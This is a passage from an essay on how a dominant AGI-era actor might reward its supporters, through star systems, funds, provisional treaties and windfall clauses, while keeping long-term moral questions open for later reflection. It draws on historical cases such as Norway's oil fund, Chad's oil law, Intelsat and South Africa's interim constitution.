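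Vetoes and seats in government, near the bottom of the earlier table of rewards, can stop an actor from using what it learns from reflection. Suppose each veto holder independently has a 90% chance of accepting the recommendation that reflection produces. The chance that all of them accept is 35% with ten holders and about 0.5% with fifty. An actor that rewarded fifty supporters with vetoes would spend almost no money, but it would have almost no chance of acting on the recommendation. A veto that only stopped people from settling other star systems before the reflection ended would do much less harm, and might help keep the question open.

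Rules about digital minds could matter most. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because digital minds can copy themselves quickly and live in many more places than humans can. Companies that own digital minds would have a reason to train them never to ask for rights. If investors obtained a rule that whoever builds a digital mind owns it, that rule could govern most of the lives ever lived. Giving every digital mind a vote would be just as consequential, because digital minds would soon have nearly all the votes and could decide everything else. MacAskill says he has no good answer to how humans and digital minds should live together, so neither rule is safe to promise a supporter.

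### Why the first division of space could last

A grant of territory in space might last indefinitely, though it looks like the easiest reward to give because there is so much territory. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains that if a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever holds it first can keep it. Owners might later sell or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until somebody invented a way round them, but a civilisation that had already discovered nearly every possible technology would have no new weapons to end the defenders' advantage.

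Settlement could also begin soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base, and then a radio telescope to receive further instructions.

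This makes the figure of 0.001% less reassuring. Once a supporter who owns one star had built the equipment to collect its energy, he would have enough within hours to launch craft towards all the other stars. The actor would have created a million possible launch sites. The gift would stay small only if something stopped the owners from claiming more.

*Governments might prefer bringing resources back*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that no government in the solar system could keep long-term control of colonies beyond the nearest few stars at most. It suggests that governments might therefore prefer to bring resources home. An actor that did this could reward supporters with energy and materials without giving up control of any star.

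Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes governing distant colonies by requiring every craft leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, that would remain more powerful than anybody in the colony. It would let people govern themselves in most respects, but it would stop them from seizing others' territory or sending out craft without a copy of itself. Such a system could keep people who were granted one star from expanding to others.

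Forethought acknowledges that the nightwatchman would itself be a form of lock-in. A fault shared by every copy could endanger every colony, and bad rules might be very hard to change. Forethought therefore wants people to settle the final rules only after careful reflection, even if that delays the first craft. It would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only those rules. An actor that wanted to safely reward supporters with star systems would have to finish much of the reflection first, and by then many supporters would have lost their leverage.

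### First come, auction or plan

If nobody agrees on rules, each place will probably go to whichever country or company reaches it first, which MacAskill calls "seizers keepers". This favours whoever is most powerful when settlement becomes possible, probably the actor and those supporters who own rockets. It also encourages waste. Forethought warns that rivals might burn much of the energy of the stars they reach just to send the next craft slightly faster.

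Investors already have an interest in early claims. *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that executive actions and stronger property rights could help double private investment in space within eight years. People will not pay for a mine on an asteroid, for example, unless they expect to keep what they dig up. This is a good argument for rights inside the solar system, though such rights are also risky, because the sun's energy could let one country or company outgrow all the others. The argument is weak for distant galaxies, since no investor today will see a return from one.

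An auction would give star systems to whoever was richest at the time. It would raise money that the actor could share with everybody, but a bonus that seemed harmless when the actor paid it could buy a supporter a star system a few years later. Paying supporters in money therefore keeps the larger questions open only while nobody is selling what reflection is meant to decide about.

Planned allocation avoids both problems but requires somebody to choose the plan. MacAskill asks whether equal shares should include future generations and digital people, and how many star systems to leave as nature reserves. Foresight Institute's *Space Development Property Rights Legal Considerations* describes a discouraging precedent. When countries divided up radio bands, each got the same allotment, so very small countries received far more than they needed and could sell the surplus. Dividing by population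 instead would reward whoever could increase their population, which might take only hours with digital minds.

The best-known recent plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and spreading power among more companies and countries. In the epilogue to its scenario, AI 2040, people receive claims to the cosmos that they can sell. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control of the companies within a decade.

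A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the group's announcement, doubts that this would happen, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims. How many could be bought depends on the price. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. If each of eight billion people had one claim, and billionaires spent all their wealth on claims, they could buy the following proportions.

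| Price of one claim | Proportion of all claims they could buy |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 100% |
| $10,000 | 20% |
| $100,000 | 2% |
| $1 million | 0.2% |

Russians sold their shares cheaply partly because they needed money and did not know what the shares were worth. People who were already comfortable and had good AI advisers might demand far more. But if billionaires became a thousand times richer before the sale, they could buy every claim even at $1 million each.

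The LessWrong post proposes banning the sale of claims, as many countries ban the sale of organs. It also proposes dividing space in stages, starting with everything within 1,000 light years. That region holds very roughly 17 million stars, which is plenty for a million supporters but less than 0.02% of the galaxy. The AI Futures Project has floated a similar scheme, distributing 10% of resources now, another 10% in a century and another 10% in a millennium. Stages would let people correct mistakes from one round before the next. They would also reduce the incentive to grab as much as possible before a single deadline, provided that supporters believed the later rounds would happen.

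80,000 Hours' *Space governance* points out that long delays might require more international agreement than anyone can get, since companies and armed forces both have reasons to move early. It suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes. An actor that decided these things before it knew which of its supporters would be strongest might make a fairer plan.

### Securing shares first and reflecting later

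Dividing resources early need not prevent reflection. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed "decoupling" deliberation from competition. He fears that competition between people and countries will speed up as AI systems join in, while people still need time to think and talk. People could agree to stop competing until they had worked out what they wanted, but that would mean halting much economic development as well as war. Christiano suggests that each person could instead have an AI system that earns money, protects their interests and keeps their options open. People could then take as long as they liked to decide what to do with the resources their systems had gathered.

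In a trust fund, trustees similarly look after an estate until a child grows up. A dominant actor could give every supporter, and preferably everybody else, a secure share of future resources and leave all decisions about its use for later. Supporters would have their reward at once without having to trust the actor to run an honest reflection, and the actor would not have to hold a coalition together for a century while its members waited. The spacecraft MacAskill describes would suit this arrangement because they could secure a place and then wait for instructions.

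Christiano estimates that delaying space settlement would lose about a billionth of the future's value per year, so the main reason to hurry is fear that others will take everything first. That fear would go away if each party's share were secure. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Christiano sees an advantage in agreeing early, before anybody knows who will become most powerful.

Christiano doubts that people understand the situation well enough to divide up the cosmos fairly now. He thinks they would do better to agree on a process for deciding, one flexible enough to cope with surprises. He also expects any version of decoupling to benefit some people at others' expense. A dominant actor's supporters would presumably use their leverage to ask for larger shares than others, and decoupling would then preserve that inequality along with the freedom to reflect.

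### Holders who reflect badly

The writer Wei Dai, who discussed the proposal with Christiano, worries that people with secure shares would reason badly and never find out. He argues that modern standards of evidence and debate spread partly because societies that ignored them risked conquest or poverty. People also adopt beliefs to show loyalty or status, so without outside pressure their standards could drift the way fashions do.

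Both men offered rough guesses about the size of the danger. Dai thought more than half of the future's potential value could disappear because people fail to deliberate properly. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to mistakes the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little to reduce the second, so on his figures a world without competition would lose about 5% more of the value. Dai pointed to recent examples of people around him accepting bad ideas, but admitted these examples could not show permanent decline. Christiano saw little evidence that such decline would be widespread.

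Permanent mistakes become more likely if people can bind themselves. One reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* expects that somebody among the world's billions of believers will tell an AI assistant to keep him faithful to his religion, and that others will copy him to prove their devotion. Suppose 2% of the people still free to change their minds do this each year, and nobody can undo it. About 18% of people would be bound after 10 years, 64% after 50 and 87% after a century. A reflection lasting five or ten years might therefore be much less affected than one lasting centuries.

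Another commenter thinks that only a small part of the cosmos would go to such people, and would be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept the same dogma for more than a few hundred years. He also says that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other ways of ending religious wars. His expectation that dogmas will fade may be too hopeful. In the past, old beliefs have often faded when the people who held them died, but MacAskill expects advanced AI to let people live indefinitely, design their descendants' preferences and lock in their own.

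Christiano's remedy is to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, which he admits is paternalistic. A dominant actor would have to attach such restrictions when it first granted the shares, because supporters could reasonably complain that adding them later took back part of their reward.

### What no holder can decide alone

Dividing resources also settles some of the questions that reflection is meant to decide. Once a million people own star systems, it is too late to decide whether anyone should own one. Future generations and digital minds created later will have no share unless somebody sets one aside for them.

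On the questions that remain, it isn't obvious that people would do better by choosing together. If many separate holders each had an independent 30% chance of reaching the right moral view, they would almost certainly put about 30% of the resources to good use. A single joint decision with the same chance of being right would have the same average result, but it would put either all of the resources to good use or none. Joint decisions have a higher average only if people judge better together than apart. They may well, since moral progress has often come from people having to defend their views against objections.

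Holders could also trade. If most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds, a minority who cared a lot could offer them part of their own shares in exchange for treating such minds well. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the gains could be enormous, but only if somebody with the right view has something to trade. That is a reason to give everybody a share, not just the actor's supporters. Secure ownership would also make threats possible. A holder who did not care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless someone who did care handed over part of their share.

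Some harms would reach far beyond the person who caused them. Forethought lists physical disasters that might spread at the speed of light, if physics allows them, and suffering on a far greater scale than factory farming. If each of a million holders had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one would cause it is about 63%. Neighbours might not hear of the harm for millions of years.

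Everyone would therefore need some common rules before dividing anything. The AI 2040 scenario bans slavery and torture everywhere, but its supplement on space, as quoted by one reader, concedes that advanced AI might need to reflect a good deal to find the exact limits of such bans. One difficulty is deciding which experiences are bad for the being that has them. People could perhaps divide the stars before settling this, but they would have to bar the owners from creating new minds there until then.

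## Ways to reward supporters and leave the larger questions open

A dominant actor that meant to wait for moral reflection would have to reward its supporters early without settling the questions that reflection is supposed to decide. Governments with a similar problem have saved a windfall and spent only its earnings, signed provisional agreements that they had to renegotiate, and guaranteed political offices for a few years while they wrote a constitution. For AI, writers have proposed that companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits, and that everyone receive benefits early. Supporters will accept such arrangements only if they expect the actor to keep its promises.

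### Norway's oil fund

Norway puts all of the state's net cash flow from oil and gas into a savings fund, and only Parliament can move money from the fund to the budget, as the Norwegian government's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* explains. Since 2001 governments have followed a rule that withdrawals should, over time, match the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4% a year. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance (2017) proposed lowering the estimate to 3%, and the government did so that spring.

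If a fund of 100 earns 3% a year after inflation and the government spends 3 each year, the fund keeps its value indefinitely. Today's citizens get better services or lower taxes, and their children can decide what to do with the 100.

The rule was probably easier to accept because it let the government spend more soon. Under the Norwegian government's *New guidelines for Norwegian economic policy*, the budget deficit before oil money was to rise from nearly 2% of the mainland economy in 2001 to about 5.5% in 2010. Withdrawals have kept rising with the fund. The government planned to take 322.4 billion kroner in 2022, or 2.6% of the fund, according to IPE, a pensions magazine. For 2027 it has proposed 608.4 billion, or 2.7% (Solsvik and Wagner, 2026, *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen*). Norwegians' yearly reward would almost double in those five years, before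 inflation, while staying about the same small fraction of the fund.

Governments can exceed 3% in bad years, and withdrawals reached 3.6% in 2021, during the pandemic. A fund that earned 3% and paid out 3.6% every year would lose more than a quarter of its value in fifty years. The government brought the figure down the next year, but IPE reports that Norway increasingly depends on the fund to pay for higher public spending. An official advisory committee has recommended looking into a rule that would instead tie spending to the cash the fund receives.

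Norwegian politicians enforce the rule on one another. The current minority government has to negotiate its budget with four other parties, so it cannot quietly take money from the fund for its own supporters.

### Chad's fund for future generations

In 1999 Chad, then one of the poorest countries in the world, adopted an oil law that Crisis Group's *Oil in Chad* (2010) describes as inspired by Norway's. The law put 10% of oil royalties and dividends into a Future Generations Fund and most of the rest into "priority sectors" such as health, education and transport. Oil companies were to pay the money into an account in London, and a committee with civil society members had to approve the spending.

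The government accepted these controls because it needed the World Bank. The oil companies would build a pipeline to the coast of Cameroon only if an international development agency took part. The World Bank's (2009) review of its own role describes how quickly it lost this leverage. In 2000 the companies paid Chad a $25 million bonus, and the government spent a large part of it on military equipment, arguing that the agreement did not cover bonuses. Oil began to flow in late 2003, earlier than planned, and its price rose. The government's annual revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to over $2 billion in 2008, almost 90% of it from oil.

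Meanwhile the war in Darfur spilled into Chad, and rebels supported by Sudan threatened President Idriss Déby. On 29 December 2005 Chad abolished the Future Generations Fund, moved its $36 million into the general budget and made security a priority sector. It also raised from 15% to 30% the share of revenue the government could spend without the committee's approval, according to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper.

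Oil & Gas Journal's *The Chadian experiment* reports that on 6 January 2006 the World Bank stopped new loans and grants to Chad and suspended $124 million already allocated to eight projects there. The Bank also froze the London account. Chad then ordered the oil companies to pay it directly or stop work. According to Crisis Group, the companies feared that Chinese competitors would replace them, and for a time they stopped paying into the account.

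By July the Bank had accepted the end of the fund. In return, Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on priority sectors, but in 2007 it spent only about 58%, mainly because military spending had risen sharply. In 2008 the Bank asked Chad to repay its loans early. Chad repaid $65.7 million, less than two weeks of that year's revenue.

The World Bank evaluators blame the failure mainly on the government's lack of commitment and doubt that any other design would have worked without that commitment. They also think that Chad spent more on the priority sectors than it would have without the Bank, so the controls had some effect while they lasted. The political scientist Robert Bates told the Mail & Guardian that Chad acted as anyone should have expected, because nothing ensured that it would keep its pledge. The Bank had the most influence before the oil flowed, when Chad still needed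 its help, but Chad's promise was about what it would do afterwards.

OGN's *Chad rejects law change objections* quotes the oil minister as saying that the law had to fit "the needs of the moment". There is a case for this, since people living on about a dollar a day have less reason than Norwegians to save for descendants who will probably be richer. However, that would have justified spending more on the poor, and the army received much of the new money.

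Chad saved a much smaller share of its revenue than Norway did, so excessive saving doesn't explain the difference. Norwegians wrote their own rule, their country was already rich, and no Norwegian government expected an armed attack on the capital. A leader who may lose power within months gains almost nothing from a fund for the next generation. A dominant actor would be as rich as Norway or far richer, but its promises to outsiders would be about as easy to break as Chad's.

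### Intelsat's provisional terms

Several governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network and postponed the question of who would control it. The United States had a large lead in communications satellites and could have built the network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States shared the project mainly to gain influence in developing countries and a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union.

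European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia put in money in return for satellite service, a share of the profits, free access to the technical information and a chance to win contracts. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network. The United States had about 60% and was guaranteed to keep more than half. On fourteen important matters, it also needed the support of partners holding another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the members could not agree on certain urgent matters within sixty days, 8.5 points were enough, so European governments could delay the network but not stop it.

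These terms were openly provisional. The treaty, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required Intelsat's committee to recommend permanent terms by the start of 1969. The United States had to call a conference within three months of the recommendation, and the members were to try to bring the new terms into force by 1 January 1970. Those terms had to protect members' investments and give every member a chance to contribute to general policy.

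The conference opened on time in February 1969, but the permanent terms took effect in February 1973, three years late. They capped American votes at 40%. They also moved management of the network from COMSAT, a company the US government had set up, to Intelsat itself, and let members set up separate regional systems under an agreed procedure.

According to Forethought, the United States agreed in 1964 to renegotiate later, even though it expected this to weaken its position. It wanted an agreement quickly and cared most about early decisions, such as which kind of satellite to use. It also expected its technical lead to shrink whatever it signed. American negotiators tried to make the provisional period last as long as possible, so that they could use the lead while they had it.

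### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to a joint project to build AGI and includes a draft treaty. MacAskill, who wrote it, stresses that many of the details are probably wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Other countries in good standing would receive 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

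Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for a time limit. If AI improves itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. Nobody today knows how to design a good one, and people would design a better one after more thought and with help from AGI. The founders would get their shares and votes immediately, but the permanent government would be designed later.

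The draft treaty has two weaknesses. The United States alone would have the simple majority needed for most decisions, and the list of major decisions does not mention claims to star systems. Major decisions, which include which rules the AI follows, when to deploy a model and any change to the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. On a literal reading, claims to star systems would need only a simple majority, so the United States could settle them by itself during the provisional period.

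The United States could also end up with a larger share of the votes than its 52% of the shares, because companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. If the two-thirds rule counts only shares that carry votes, the United States would then meet it alone, though it would still need five other founders for a major decision.

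The timing is a more serious problem. In 1964 the United States expected to grow weaker, so it gave up little by promising to renegotiate. A country that led in AGI might expect its lead to grow every month, and the longer the provisional terms lasted, the more reason it would have to keep them. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make the trade in that case. It also leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments once one of them had a decisive advantage.

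### South Africa's interim constitution

Officials and soldiers who had run apartheid could have wrecked South Africa's move to democracy. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a leading communist ally of the African National Congress (ANC), proposed "sunset clauses" that would share power with the ruling National Party for a fixed number of years and protect the jobs or pensions of state employees. The ANC accepted much of the proposal, which shaped the 1993 interim constitution.

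Under that constitution, any party with 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could join the cabinet, and any party with 80 could name a deputy president. This arrangement was to last until 1999. In the April 1994 election the National Party won 82 seats, so the former president, F. W. de Klerk, became one of Nelson Mandela's two deputies. Existing officials kept their jobs, subject to later laws, and had a right to a fair pension.

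Meanwhile the two houses of Parliament, sitting together, had two years to write a permanent constitution. The parties had agreed in advance on 34 principles that could not be amended, including equal rights, independent courts and some powers for the provinces. A new Constitutional Court had to certify that the final text respected every principle. The text also needed a two-thirds majority, or 327 of the 490 members, and the ANC had 312.

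Parliament adopted a text in May 1996, just within the deadline. In September the court refused to certify it, partly because it gave the provinces too little power. Parliament corrected it, the court approved it in December, and it came into force in February 1997. By then the National Party had left the government, unhappy that power-sharing would end in 1999 as agreed, but its departure did not endanger the new constitution.

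Supporters of the old government accepted guarantees that would expire partly because some of what they received had no expiry date. The interim constitution promised amnesty for political crimes, although a commission later granted it to only a minority of the roughly 7,000 people who applied. The interim and final constitutions both protected private property. The final constitution allowed expropriation with compensation, so the question of land remained open in law, but in practice most owners kept their land. The ANC government planned to redistribute 30% of farmland within five years and was still far from that target two decades later.

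The parties had therefore settled some very important matters before the elected assembly met. A peaceful transition probably required this, and the principles were mostly good ones. A dominant actor could similarly agree on a few limits with its supporters and leave everything else to reflection, but it would have to choose those limits before it had reflected much.

### The Windfall Clause

In a 2020 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, a promise AI companies would make now to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits they earn later. They measured those profits as a share of world economic output.

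Suppose world output is $120 trillion, and a company signs a version with these terms:

- It pays nothing on yearly profits below 0.1% of world output ($120 billion).
- It pays 1% on profits between that level and 1% of world output ($1.2 trillion).
- It pays 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher.

A company with profits of $2 trillion would pay about $171 billion, or 8.5%. If it thought it had one chance in a thousand of ever earning that much in a given year, the promise would have an expected cost of only $171 million for that year. This makes the clause cheap to sign early. Investors who bought shares afterwards would know about the clause and pay a little less, so they could not say that the company had taken away something they had paid for.

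A Windfall Clause pays the public with money that would otherwise go to shareholders, who are among the actor's supporters, so it gives an inner circle nothing. It could still help the actor wait, because outsiders who expected a share of the gains would have less reason to fight the actor. It also leaves open what the money is for, apart from a general purpose such as benefiting humanity.

Its main weakness is enforcement, because the company would have to pay only after it had become extremely powerful. It could move profits to another company, hire every good lawyer or ignore the judgment. A court can make an ordinary rich company pay, but a dominant actor could by definition overrule the court.

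No leading AI company seems to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest thing was OpenAI's cap on profits, which new investors helped to end before there was any surplus to share. Investors could put the same pressure on a Windfall Clause if they were able to renegotiate it, so it would need an outside party with the right to refuse changes.

### Buying support with early benefits

Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, suggests winning support for reflection by giving people good lives first. He argues that most people don't try to maximise anything and are content once they have what they need, which advanced AI could provide many times over. A society could then restrict the most dangerous uses of AI, speed up medicine and education, and let people gradually come to favour careful reflection. Arel thinks this would make people willing to wait and, later, to act on what reflection recommended.

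Early benefits have an advantage over the other arrangements because people don't have to trust a promise about the distant future. They can see whether their income has risen this year.

Alaska has tried something similar on a small scale. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the earnings. In 1999, when officials asked whether they could spend some of the earnings on public services, about 83% of voters said no. The dividend gave almost every household a reason to guard the fund. But the dividend also became hard to reduce, and politicians have fought over its size for most of the past decade.

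Arel's argument is weaker for the people who matter most to a dominant actor. The general public may be easy to satisfy, but the actor's founders, generals and largest investors include more people whose desire for more hardly weakens as they gain more. Arel is encouraged that the leaders of several AI companies signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, which commit in general terms to safe and widely beneficial AI. Signing required no sacrifice, however, and Arel allows that companies may be "safety washing". He also recognises that a country that slowed down alone might become uncompetitive.

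### Which promises supporters could believe

The table sets out what each arrangement gave supporters and what it left open.

| Arrangement | What people receive early | What stays undecided | Who enforces it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | A yearly payment of about 3% of the fund | How later generations use the fund | Parliament and voters | In use since 2001, with higher withdrawals in crises |
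| Chad's fund | About 90% of direct oil revenue | How later generations use the other 10% | The World Bank | Abolished about two years after the oil began to flow |
| Intelsat | Service, profits, technology and votes | Permanent voting and management | The members, who all needed the network | Replaced three years late |
| South Africa | Cabinet seats, jobs, pensions and amnesty | Most of the permanent constitution | A court, a deadline and a two-thirds rule | Replaced within three years |
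| Windfall Clause | Nothing until profits are enormous | How to spend the money | Courts | Apparently unused |
| Broad early benefits | Income, health care and services | The long-run future | The public, if it can still punish the actor | Alaska's dividend has lasted since 1982 |

South Africa's guarantees were probably the easiest to believe when the parties made them, because they lasted only five years and the ANC needed the officials and soldiers throughout. The ANC was also 15 votes short of the majority that would have let it write the constitution alone. Intelsat's partners could rely on the United States because it wanted ground stations in their countries and they controlled the right to build them. The Windfall Clause is the hardest to believe because nobody receives anything until the company is strong enough to refuse to pay.

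A dominant actor would be much harder to hold to any of these arrangements. If the ANC had not needed officials, investors or foreign goodwill, the Constitutional Court could only have advised it. Chad's enforcer had lawyers, froze accounts and suspended $124 million in aid, but Chad still won within months because it had found other money.

Forethought suggests physical controls for this reason. The leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut down the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted AI model, and decrypting it would require two-thirds of them to agree. Neither control depends on a court, so a country about to become dominant would have to defeat them by force or theft. They might fail if that country copied the model while it was running, or secretly trained its own. The switches could also let one founder threaten the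 other eight and demand an irreversible reward.

AI-enforced contracts would be stronger if they became possible, but they would bind the parties to whatever they had agreed. An actor could also give away control of the reserve before becoming dominant, as in Christiano's decoupling, where each person's own AI system holds that person's share. To take the shares back, the actor would have to confront millions of owners, whereas Chad's government only had to persuade a few oil companies to redirect their payments.

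The actor would have to adopt all of these safeguards while it still depends on others. Even a leader who sincerely wanted to wait might hesitate to do so, because she would be competing with rivals who had not accepted similar limits.

### Whether provisional terms stay provisional

Some provisional arrangements have lasted for decades. West Germany's founders called their 1949 constitution the Basic Law because they intended it to serve only until Germany was reunited. The East German states joined under it in 1990, and Germany still uses it. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948, partly because they expected an international trade organisation to take over. That organisation was never created, and the agreement remained provisional until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

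These are the famous examples, and people probably forget provisional arrangements that ended on time, just as they forget closed government programs. The rule for what happens if nobody agrees on a replacement may matter more than any general tendency for provisional arrangements to last. The UK Foreign Office text shows that Intelsat's provisional terms stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them, whatever the target date. A member that liked the provisional terms could therefore gain by stalling, and the United States did want to prolong them. Talks succeeded largely because the other members were becoming less dependent on American technology.

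South Africa's negotiators made stalling much less attractive, because a party that blocked agreement risked getting a constitution it liked less. If the assembly could not reach a two-thirds majority, a panel of experts would try to find a compromise. If that failed, a text with simple majority support could go to a referendum, where it needed 60%. If the referendum failed too, the country would elect a new assembly, which could adopt a text with 60%. In 1871, Japan's leaders had a simpler end date, because their colleagues would eventually return from their voyage.

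MacAskill's draft treaty for AGI has a deadline but no rule for what happens if the members miss it. Changing the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any replacement, and the provisional terms would presumably continue. A rule ending the project at the deadline would put more pressure on everybody to agree, but it would be dangerous. It might leave superintelligent systems without any lawful authority over them, and the members might extend the old terms just to avoid that. South Africa's approach seems safer. The founders could agree in advance that, if the members miss the deadline, an independent body would draft terms and a wider vote would choose between them.

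Even a successful renegotiation would leave some rewards in place. Intelsat's members could cut the American vote to 40% in 1973, but the treaty had already required them to protect everyone's investment. The AGI draft gives founders a share of all profits as well as votes. Members might write a fairer constitution at the end of the provisional period, but one country would still own 52% of whatever the project had earned by then, including any star systems it had claimed.
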